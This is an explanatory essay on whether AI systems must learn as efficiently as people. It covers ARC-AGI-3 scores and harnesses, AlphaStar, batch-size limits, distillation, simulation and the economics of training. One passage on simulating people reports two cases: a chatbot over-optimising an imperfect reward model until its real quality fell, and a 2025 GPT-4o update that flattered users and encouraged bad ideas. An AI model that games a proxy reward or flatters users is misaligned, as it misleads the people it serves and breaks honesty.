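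Which hours to count depends on which of the quantities from the first section someone wants to save. Imagined practice saves real experience but uses computation. If real attempts are slow or dangerous, only the two hours of real play matter, and EfficientZero V2 is a real shortcut. Ignoring the imagined hours would be misleading, though, when asking whether the brain has a better method of learning. Those hours still add no new facts about the world, so a program's success with them shows that two hours of play held much more useful information than DQN extracted.

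### How slow training produces a fast learner

DQN and EfficientZero V2 start learning each game with random parameters. Another approach, called meta-learning or learning to learn, is to train a system slowly on many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, and a coin toss decides which is on the left. A network gets ten pulls and sees the result of each, and then a new round begins with a new coin toss. After every round, training adjusts the network's parameters slightly to increase its winnings. The network can improve by trying one machine, staying with it if it pays and switching if it doesn't. Always choosing the left machine wouldn't help, because it is the better one only half the time.

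After thousands of rounds, the parameters contain this strategy, and the researchers can stop changing them. In a new round, one payout makes it 90% likely that the network has found the better machine, and a second raises this to about 99%. The network now learns which machine is better in one or two pulls, using only the results from that round. It needed thousands of rounds to become this quick, and it is quick only on problems like the ones it trained on. If both machines paid out half the time, its strategy would make it switch back and forth for no benefit.

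Pretraining appears to have a similar effect on language models, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Every document has its own names, notation and subject, so a model predicts the end of a document better if it can learn these from the beginning. Over trillions of tokens, training favors parameters that do this well, which produces in-context learning. The sequences with hidden rules described in the previous section train the same ability without any words.

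If childhood is a kind of pretraining, as Knoche argues, the fair comparison for a person learning a new game is a model that has finished its training, not an untrained network.

### A test of learning without instructions

François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence be defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of games is highly skilled but may have little intelligence. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests based on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's first interactive test.

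The test consists of 135 small games invented for it. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. An easy first level shows how the game works, and later levels combine its rules in harder ways. The games avoid letters, numbers and recognizable objects such as keys, so a player can rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can block one another. The games are also turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

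Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule. Individual testers often failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

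The score for each level compares how many actions the AI took with the number for a typical person who finished the level:

level score = (person's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, a cap limits the credit for beating the person, and later levels count for more. The score counts only actions in the game, so the time the AI spends thinking between them doesn't affect it.

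When the test came out in March 2026, the best score on the 55 games used to rank leading models was 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. To save money, the organizers stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finished was worth at least about 4%. The best model therefore finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counted more heavily. Its score was low mainly because it failed to work out the games, rather than because it finished them slowly.

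By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the best score to 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under different ones.

### What the model is allowed to remember

The two September scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model each screen and passes its chosen action to the game. Leading models write long private reasoning before they answer. The standard harness discards this reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning, and when the record no longer fits in the model's input, it uses the model developer's own system to condense it.

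| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Ranking set | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public set, easier | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Ranking set | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI ran the July comparison after its researchers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out each game from scratch on every turn. When it could keep its reasoning between turns, the model thought less before each action, stuck to its plans and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect with Astra. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, even with its extra-reasoning setting off.

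Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores come from different tests, and acknowledges that the site had made the same comparison. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is the fairer measure of progress between March and September.

ARC Prize considers the standard harness the best way to compare companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the human testers' conditions, because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Playing through the standard harness is more like playing with severe amnesia and a notebook.

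A harness can also give a model too much help. In tests before the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without assistance and 97.1% with a Duke University harness developed on a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. Scores from harnesses built around particular games partly reflect the work of the people who built them, so the official ranking excludes them.

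With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could win.

### A simulator made of notes

Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. They list where objects are, what each control does and which actions to take, in order, using a shorthand the model made up as it played. In another harness, which let it run its own programs, Astra wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

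Like EfficientZero V2, Astra builds a simulator, corrects it against the real game and plans inside it. But Astra does this within a single game, from a handful of observations and without changing any parameters. Smaller systems have had some success with a similar approach. ARC Prize gave first place in a mid-2026 contest to a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem. *Schema* (2026) tests a method that discovers the rules of an unknown game by writing a program for them.

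The best entries in an earlier contest, in the summer of 2025, worked quite differently. The winner was a small network that learned during play which actions changed the picture and tried as many of these as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Neither it nor the runner-up had a good way to guess what a game was about, so both relied partly on chance to reach a solution.

### The training behind the score

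An action count doesn't include what the player learned before the game. OpenAI hasn't published the size of Astra's training set, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens give an idea of the scale. Astra's score therefore supports Knoche's claim that a neural network can learn quickly once it has a good foundation, but it doesn't show that building the foundation takes any less training. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which accounts for earlier knowledge and experience, the action count alone can't show which player is more intelligent.

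The designers tried to deal with this by making every game new and the private games unlike the public ones. That stops a model from memorizing solutions, but a company could still generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes evidence that something like this had happened with the foundation's two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colors that the puzzles' numbers stand for, although the instructions hadn't mentioned them. Whether Astra's training included many games in the style of the new test isn't public. If it did, the comparison isn't really between two newcomers, because Astra would be more like the network that has played thousands of rounds on the slot machines.

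*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that similar action counts, or even similar sequences of moves, don't show that people and machines formed the same ideas about a game. Lake and colleagues had proposed looking for differences by changing the goal after the player had learned the game. Someone who understands Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by just a few points. Astra's written rules should make such changes easy, but its score doesn't measure how well it handles them.

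The score also doesn't measure computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, which is far more than a person costs, even where the model needs fewer actions. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike the real world. Astra also learns each game only in context, so it has to start again next time unless someone saves its notes. A person who comes back a month later will probably remember how the game works.

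## Whether training can be made shorter in calendar time

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the highest league of StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Its main training took 44 days, during which its players completed roughly 13,300 years of play.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes a game, that is 18.5 years of play. This training put the program above 84% of ranked human players. Twelve versions then trained by reinforcement learning, playing against one another and against saved copies of earlier versions. Three were meant to play people, and the other nine were used to find weaknesses to exploit. After 44 days, the three main versions ranked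 above 99.8% of players.

The paper gives no total for the playing time, so 13,300 years is an estimate from its other figures. Each of the twelve versions had its own training setup, which processed about 50,000 game steps a second. The software replayed each record twice, so about 25,000 of those steps were new. On average, 0.37 seconds of game time passed between one step and the next:

12 × 25,000 × 0.37 seconds × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2×10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,300 years

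If "replayed twice" means that the software used each record three times in all, the total falls to about 8,900 years.

Each setup played 16,000 matches at once and gathered about 9,250 seconds of play every second, so on these figures the average match ran at a little over half normal speed. Training took less calendar time because 192,000 matches ran side by side, like the farmer's many fields in section two. The players received the latest parameters every ten seconds, and in that time each setup collected more than a day of play.

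The Register (2019) calculated that renting the 384 specialized processors for 44 days would have cost an outsider about $3.2 million. An earlier version trained for 14 days, and HEXUS reported that each of that version's AI players trained on up to 200 years of StarCraft play.

### Steps that have to wait for each other

Playing games or reading text in parallel doesn't remove the wait between updates, so a training run takes at least as long as its number of steps multiplied by the time per step.

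The earlier figure of about 140,000 steps for Trinity Large comes from dividing the number of tokens in its training text by its batch size. If every batch had held 134 million tokens, the run would have taken about 127,000 steps, but Arcee AI started with smaller batches. The run lasted 33 days, so each step took about 20 seconds on average.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on about 300 billion tokens. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives its batch size as about 3.2 million tokens, and calculates that Dante's *Divine Comedy* would fill 3.9% of one batch. At that size, training took about 94,000 steps. Trinity Large was trained on 57 times as much text in only one and a half times as many steps, because its batches were about 42 times larger.

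### How large a batch can usefully be

Developers can't shorten training indefinitely by enlarging batches. Each batch gives an estimate of the direction in which the parameters should move. As in an opinion poll, a bigger sample improves the estimate, but once the estimate is good, doubling the sample hardly changes it, and most of the extra computation is wasted.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula for training a model to a given level of performance:

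(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and E is the number of examples processed. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach the target, with batches of unlimited size, and E_min is the fewest examples, with very small batches. If a developer runs twice the minimum number of steps, the first bracket equals 1, so the second must also equal 1, and the run needs twice the minimum data. Getting within 10% of the minimum number of steps requires 11 times the minimum data.

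The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min, the size at which steps and data are both double their minimum. If a model needs at least 50,000 steps and at least 5 trillion tokens, its critical batch size is 100 million tokens, and the formula gives:

| Batch size | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 550,000 | 5.5 trillion |
| 100 million (critical) | 100,000 | 10 trillion |
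| 1 billion | 55,000 | 55 trillion |

This model needs at least 50,000 training steps no matter how many chips the developer buys. At one second per step, they would take only 14 hours.

McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch size depended on the task, ranging from tens of thousands of pictures to millions of moves in the video game Dota 2. The limit also rises during training. Early on, nearly any text is enough to work out how the network should be adjusted. Later, the remaining errors are subtler and differ from one passage to the next, so it takes more text to find a reliable adjustment.

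Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) measured this directly on two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training, continued training each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the loss. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. They then trained the smaller model with batches that grew in the same way, and it reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43% fewer steps.

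Critical batch size seems to depend little on model size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that with the same amount of text, a model with eight times as many parameters had a critical batch size only about 20% larger. Increasing the amount of text had a much larger effect. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) also found that critical batch size depends on the amount of data, not model size, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different formula.

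Merrill and colleagues say these earlier results suggest that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text. A hundred times as much text would then allow batches ten times larger and need only ten times as many steps. It isn't clear how this fits with the leveling off they measured themselves.

The 2018 formula also fails for a now common training schedule, in which developers keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that during the constant phase, small batches at first needed less text to reach a given loss, as the formula predicts, but at lower losses larger batches needed less text as well as fewer steps. So over part of the range, a developer can save both time and data by using larger batches.

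### Saving data can cost years

Developers can get more from a small amount of text by training on it many times, as the section on data needs described, but the extra passes take time. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that they work best with unusually small batches. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on a billion tokens, reached a loss of 2.977 with batches of about 262,000 tokens, compared with 3.124 with batches eight times larger. The randomness of small batches probably helps prevent overfitting.

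Training with small batches takes many steps. Min used the fitted curves to estimate that the same approach, applied to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text, would require 214 passes over the text in batches of about 6.3 million tokens. That is 340 million steps, which would take 22.6 years at 2.1 seconds per step.

This is a little longer than the twenty years that Chiang's character Ana thought experience required, but the closeness is a coincidence of Min's assumptions. Min extrapolated the number from models at least 46 times smaller, texts thousands of times smaller and a simulation of chip performance, and calls it illustrative. Extra chips could shorten each step. In Min's simulation, putting eight times as many chips on each part of the batch gives a speedup of 3.75 times. Even if that speedup applied in full, the run would take six years.

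More chips can also make the result worse. When training was limited to the time it takes to run 8,000 steps, Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with a large batch on 64 chips. When the limit was four times as long, a smaller batch on 16 chips gave a lower loss than the large batch on 64.

### Chips waiting for messages

Each training step also takes a minimum amount of time. A network's layers run in order, and when many chips share a layer, they have to exchange results before the next layer can start. Dividing the work among more chips leaves each with less arithmetic, but messages still take time to arrive, so eventually the chips spend most of the step waiting.

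Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this for a three-month run in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They estimated that moving data would start to waste a significant share of the chips' capacity above about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time and several thousand times the computation for Trinity Large. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts this point at 2×10²⁸ FLOP and the "latency wall" at 2×10³¹. At the wall, unavoidable delays would fill the whole training period, so extra chips wouldn't help. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI judged that runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

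These limits also depend on the batch size. Only so many steps fit into three months, so a developer who wants to do more computation has to do more in each step, which larger batches allow if they remain useful. The estimates are of the largest run that can fit into three months, so they leave plenty of room to finish a run of today's size sooner.

### Speed records and yearly gains

The simplest measure of progress in training speed is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the programmer Keller Jordan started in 2024. Entrants try to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest started from a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes in May 2024. The record fell to about 25 minutes in early October, 5 minutes in November and 3 minutes in January 2025. Progress then slowed, and the record was a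 little under two and a half minutes that autumn.

Karpathy's program trained on 10 billion tokens and the three-minute version on 0.73 billion, so nearly all of the 15-fold speedup up to that point came from reaching the same loss with less text. Many improvements were easy to find because the starting program reproduced a 2019 model, and some of the tricks work only for small models. But at least one has proved useful at a much larger scale. In 2025, Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a method of updating parameters that Jordan introduced in the contest.

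For large models, researchers usually estimate how much the computation needed for the same result falls each year. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they define "the same result" differently.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3 times a year. Researchers at Epoch AI later combined scores from many ability tests into a single scale and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty. We would expect a higher estimate from test scores because they also improve with better data and better training after pretraining.

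The highest estimates are for catch-up progress. In 2025 Aaron Scher estimated that the computation needed to match what a leading model has already done falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the estimation method. Developers who are catching up know what is possible and can train on the leading model's answers, so their progress is a poor guide to how fast anyone can reach a new level of ability.

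Even the lowest of the three estimates may not apply everywhere. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements behind the first estimate on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. The estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over 11 years. They attributed most of the difference to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation.

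Developers could use these gains to finish training sooner, but most have used them to train better models. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months, which leading developers would reach around 2027 if the trend continued.

The limit exists because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods, and may finish first. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date and can use only what was available when it started. If chips and methods together improve g-fold each year, a run of T years achieves an amount of learning proportional to

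T × g^(−T)

which is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln g. If methods improve 3 times a year and chips 1.3 times, g is 3.9 and the best length is about nine months. If methods improve 6 times a year, it falls to just under six months. Faster progress is therefore a reason to wait longer before starting, and then to train for less time.

### Learning once and copying

A finished model never has to be trained again, because anyone with the file can copy it. At two bytes per parameter, Trinity Large takes up 800 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 11 minutes, and the copy has everything the original learned in 33 days of training.

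AlphaStar is a more extreme case. Its twelve versions averaged about 1,100 years of play each, by the estimate above. What each version learned about StarCraft could be compressed into the 55 million parameters it needs to play a match, or 220 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A trained version ran on a single high-end gaming card.

Copying a file works only between networks with the same design. Distillation also works between different designs, because the new network learns from the old one's answers. The old network can be much stronger than the new one. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions written by a Google model that reasons at length. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 27% to 50%.

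Being taught can also work better than practicing alone. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that another 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on the same contest after long reinforcement learning. It scored 73% when it learned instead from solutions by DeepSeek's much larger R1.

In both cases somebody had already paid for the teacher's training and for the student's pretraining.

A person can teach too, but can't transfer the connections in their brain to someone else. No instrument can read the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses in a living person or set them in another. Even if one could, no two brains have the same wiring, so the values from one would have no matching places in the other. Two copies of a neural network have the same layout, so the thousandth parameter has the same function in both.

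Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, regards this as a major advantage of digital minds, because copies can learn from different data and pool the changes, whereas people have to share what they know in sentences. At 150 words a minute and about one bit per letter, speech carries around 12 bits a second. At that rate, it would take about 16,000 years to speak as many bits as Trinity Large's file contains. The real difference is smaller, because the file surely contains much less useful knowledge than its size suggests and a good explanation draws on what the listener already knows. Still, every medical student spends years learning what thousands of doctors already know.

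### Results that take weeks to appear

None of this helps when results are slow to arrive. Suppose a model is learning to run advertising campaigns, and each campaign takes four weeks to show a result. If every update has to wait for the results of the last one, the model gets 13 updates a year. Running a thousand campaigns at once on a thousand copies of the model would make each update more reliable, but the model would still get only 13 updates a year.

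Developers can overlap the waits for results. AlphaStar learned from matches that slightly older versions of it had played, and a company could likewise start new campaigns every day and update the model as results came in. Each result would reflect choices made by a four-week-old version of the model. That works well if the model changes slowly, but testing a completely new strategy would still take four weeks.

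Another way is to predict the outcome from early signs, such as the number of people who click on an advertisement on the first day. A large training run takes weeks or months, so AI researchers routinely train small models and use a scaling law to predict how a large one would turn out. Someone has to finish enough slow cases first to learn which early signs to trust, and the prediction may fail for a case unlike those cases.

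Experiments on living things often can't be sped up. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so it takes about that long to find out whether a drug given from youth extends its life. But past experiments can sometimes replace new ones. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 shapes that scientists had worked out over roughly half a century. Training took about 11 days, and the program often needs only minutes to predict a shape that might have taken months to find in a laboratory.

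### How far simulation helps

Robots were once a standard example of slow learning, because a robot falls at the same speed however fast its computer is. Simulation has largely removed this obstacle for walking. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Younggyo Seo and colleagues used one gaming graphics card to train controllers for two humanoid robots in a simulator, where thousands of simulated robots practiced at once. The software varied the robots' weight, the friction of the ground and the pushes they received, so that the real robots would fall within the range of conditions already practiced. After 15 minutes of training, the controllers could make real robots walk, which babies usually take about a year to learn.

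The result depended on a good simulator. Engineers know the equations for stiff legs on hard ground and can measure a robot's motors. They are much worse at simulating a wet shirt, a tangled cable or a soft tomato. A controller trained on simulated tomatoes may therefore learn a grip that fails on real ones, and engineers can only find out by testing it. Walking is also a small part of what a child learns in that first year.

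When no one can write down the equations for a simulator, a network can learn from video how scenes change. The Waymo World Model, a driving simulator announced in 2026, is based on one such network, Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser measurements of events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado, so the company can practice them thousands of times without waiting for one to happen. But Waymo already had a long record of real driving by then, and it still needs real roads to check whether the simulation is accurate.

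People are probably the hardest thing to simulate. Companies that train chatbots ask people to compare answers, then train a reward model to predict their choices. The chatbot can practice against this model millions of times, far more often than people could rate it. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that with more training against an imperfect reward model, a chatbot's predicted ratings kept rising, but its quality, measured by a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment, rose at first and then fell.

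Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in automatic tests and a small user trial. Within days, users found that it flattered them and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it. Part of the cause was training on users' thumbs-up ratings, which arrive within seconds. It may take months to learn whether a conversation did someone good, and no company has a tested simulator to predict this.

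So the claim that experience takes its own time holds only for lessons that depend on slow events nobody has recorded or can simulate well. Even then, only the first learner has to wait. Five such lessons of four years each take twenty years if each builds on the last, but four years if different copies of the model can learn them at the same time.

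## Whether AI needs to learn as efficiently as people

A model that needs thousands of times more examples than a person can still be a good investment, because its developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as customers want. Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument, although he also thinks models learn badly. He imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would reach retirement age after reading only a small part of the code, and could only ever work on one project at a time. A developer with enough chips can train a model on all of it and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

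### The price of a lesson

Suppose an insurance company has routine claims that each take a person an hour to check. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy:

- Training one person costs $100,000. That person then checks 2,000 claims a year for 20 years, at a wage of $30 per claim.
- Teaching the same skill to a pretrained model costs $1 billion, mostly for human experts and computation.
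- Running the model and checking its work costs $10 per claim.
- The developer replaces the model after a year.

The person's training adds $2.50 to the cost of each claim, for a total of $32.50. The model's training costs 10,000 times as much, but spread over a billion claims, it adds only $1 to each, for a total of $11. With 10 million claims, it would add $100 to each, and the person would be much cheaper.

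Leaving aside the cost of teaching it, the model saves $22.50 per claim. The developer therefore recovers the $1 billion after about 44 million claims, which is a year's work for some 22,000 people. The same calculation gives the most that is worth spending to teach a model any job with these costs:

| People doing the job | Most worth spending for a year's use |
|---|---|
| 1 | $45,000 |
| 20 | $900,000 |
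| 1,000 | $45 million |
| 22,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 million | $45 billion |

For a job that a million people do, a very wasteful way of learning is affordable. For a job that only one person does, it isn't. If researchers cut the cost of teaching a skill tenfold, it would become worth automating jobs that a tenth as many people do. (Developers can also reuse most of their examples to train the next model, so the true cost per year is probably lower than in this example.)

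Patel thinks the revenue of AI companies already shows how much money there is in training models on common tasks, even inefficiently.

### Jobs that training can't cover in advance

Patel thinks how much of a job consists of common tasks depends more on the job than on AI. He gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of work so predictable that older technology could automate it. Other jobs, he says, including software engineering, involve problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes each of them more useful.

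Some skills are also missing from the data because nobody has written them down. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, in which 80% said AI had made them more productive but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's earnings. According to the article, the gap exists because a few experts carry much of a company's know-how in their heads and models don't keep what they learn on the job, so staff have to guide them repeatedly, like new employees. Devotion sells a remedy for this, so it has an interest in that explanation. Companies may also just need time to reorganize their work around a new tool.

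In the insurance example, if 20 people in one office handle claims in an unusual way, teaching a model their method has to cost less than $900,000 a year to be worthwhile. A new colleague learns the method from a few corrections a day, but according to Patel, a model needs examples from hundreds of experts to learn a skill reliably. An office of 20 can't supply them. A developer could pool corrections from thousands of offices, but the model would mostly learn what the offices have in common, and many customers would refuse to share their records.

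### Learning on the job

The cheapest solution is to write the office's method down and include it in the model's input. The model then learns the method in context, as GPT-6 Astra did with unfamiliar games by keeping notes. This works well for rules that fit in a manual, but less well for judgment that experts can't put into words. The model also has to process the notes again every time it uses them.

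Devotion puts a second model between the staff and the large one. This second model continually learns how the organization works and rewrites each request before passing it on. Mark Girolami, one of the founders, thinks today's models fail to learn from experience mainly because of how companies design and deploy them, not necessarily because of a basic flaw in the networks.

Another start-up, Trajectory, changes the model's parameters. According to Inc. Russia, a customer connects an openly available model to its workplace software, collects feedback on the model's work and lets the platform retrain the model automatically. The legal AI company Harvey uses this to teach models the finer points of analyzing contracts. Trajectory's founders compare an ordinary model to a brilliant graduate student starting a first job, and say the economy values 30 years of experience more. Retraining makes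 the lessons last, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples the model needs to learn them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks agents should learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the "big world hypothesis" behind the company the two men founded. According to this hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only learn an approximation of it and has to keep correcting that approximation. If that's right, no amount of training before release can replace learning afterwards.

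A network that learns continuously may forget old things as it learns new ones, like the small network that learned about penguins. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units in the network. But the best-known published tests of the method, from 2024, mainly concerned a different problem, in which networks trained for a long time gradually lose their ability to learn anything new.

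### How models did on paid work in 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests models on 240 commissions from the freelance website Upwork, including logos, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each. Human judges decide whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best model succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports a best score of 41.3% on November 10, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The next best model scored 21.3%.

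This is strong evidence that models can take on a lot of new work without learning as efficiently as people. Each project was a new assignment, and the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. But many of the projects were of familiar kinds, and developers may have paid experts to supply examples of similar work. Patel would therefore also expect this improvement from companies adding more data.

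Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that models could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Uneven training data could explain this pattern, but so could models' difficulty with professional software.

Checking the work can also be expensive. When a client wanted a bathroom redesigned, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then delivered an attractive picture from an image generator that didn't match it. An automatic judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%.

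The center allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 of computation per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result could cost as much as $950, while the freelancers earned about $600 per project on average. Most projects cost less than the limit, and a higher success rate would lower the cost of each acceptable result. But a customer also has to pay someone to check which results are acceptable.

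Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that models could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham looked at this test and two similar ones in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. An ordinary job also requires talking to the client, working out what is needed and keeping a project going for months.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) came closer to ordinary employment by testing models on the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the background information themselves, and the researchers held them to the same standards as colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the marking criteria. That is useful help, but other people would still have a lot to finish.

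### A human lifetime as a forecast

Cotra's well-known forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), used the comparison between machines and growing children. It estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of the time, to train a "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew the answer, so Cotra used six estimates based on biology and gave each a probability. The probabilities here come from her report, and the medians come from *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her work.

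| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸, after adjustments | 5% |
| A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback within hours or days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| A network of roughly brain size that gets feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
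| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned a 10% probability to even the largest estimate being too small. Combined with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better methods, her estimates gave a median date of about 2050.

The brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime. Cotra multiplied this by roughly 1,000, partly because models already needed far more data than people and partly because things people make often cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to produce as their natural counterparts. She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used and reduced the probability of amounts they could easily afford, which raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

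She gave the lifetime estimate only 5% because it implied that transformative AI was already cheap to train. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would have trained such a model by then.

Training runs have since passed 10²⁴ FLOP, including GPT-4's, but GPT-4 didn't cause anything like an industrial revolution. A lifetime's computation therefore wasn't enough to cause one with the methods of 2022, unless the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate.

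This doesn't contradict Cotra, who expected the unadjusted figure to be too low. Comparison with her adjusted median is a more serious test. Outsiders estimate that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching Grok 4 with 2020 methods would have taken about 240 times as much computation, or roughly 10²⁹ FLOP.

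On that calculation, developers have already passed the adjusted median, yet the world economy is growing far more slowly than the 30% a year that Cotra associated with transformative AI. This makes the lifetime estimate less likely for neural networks like today's. The estimate could still be right, because her range extended far above the median, and methods that have become three times better at predicting text may not have improved as much at economically useful work.

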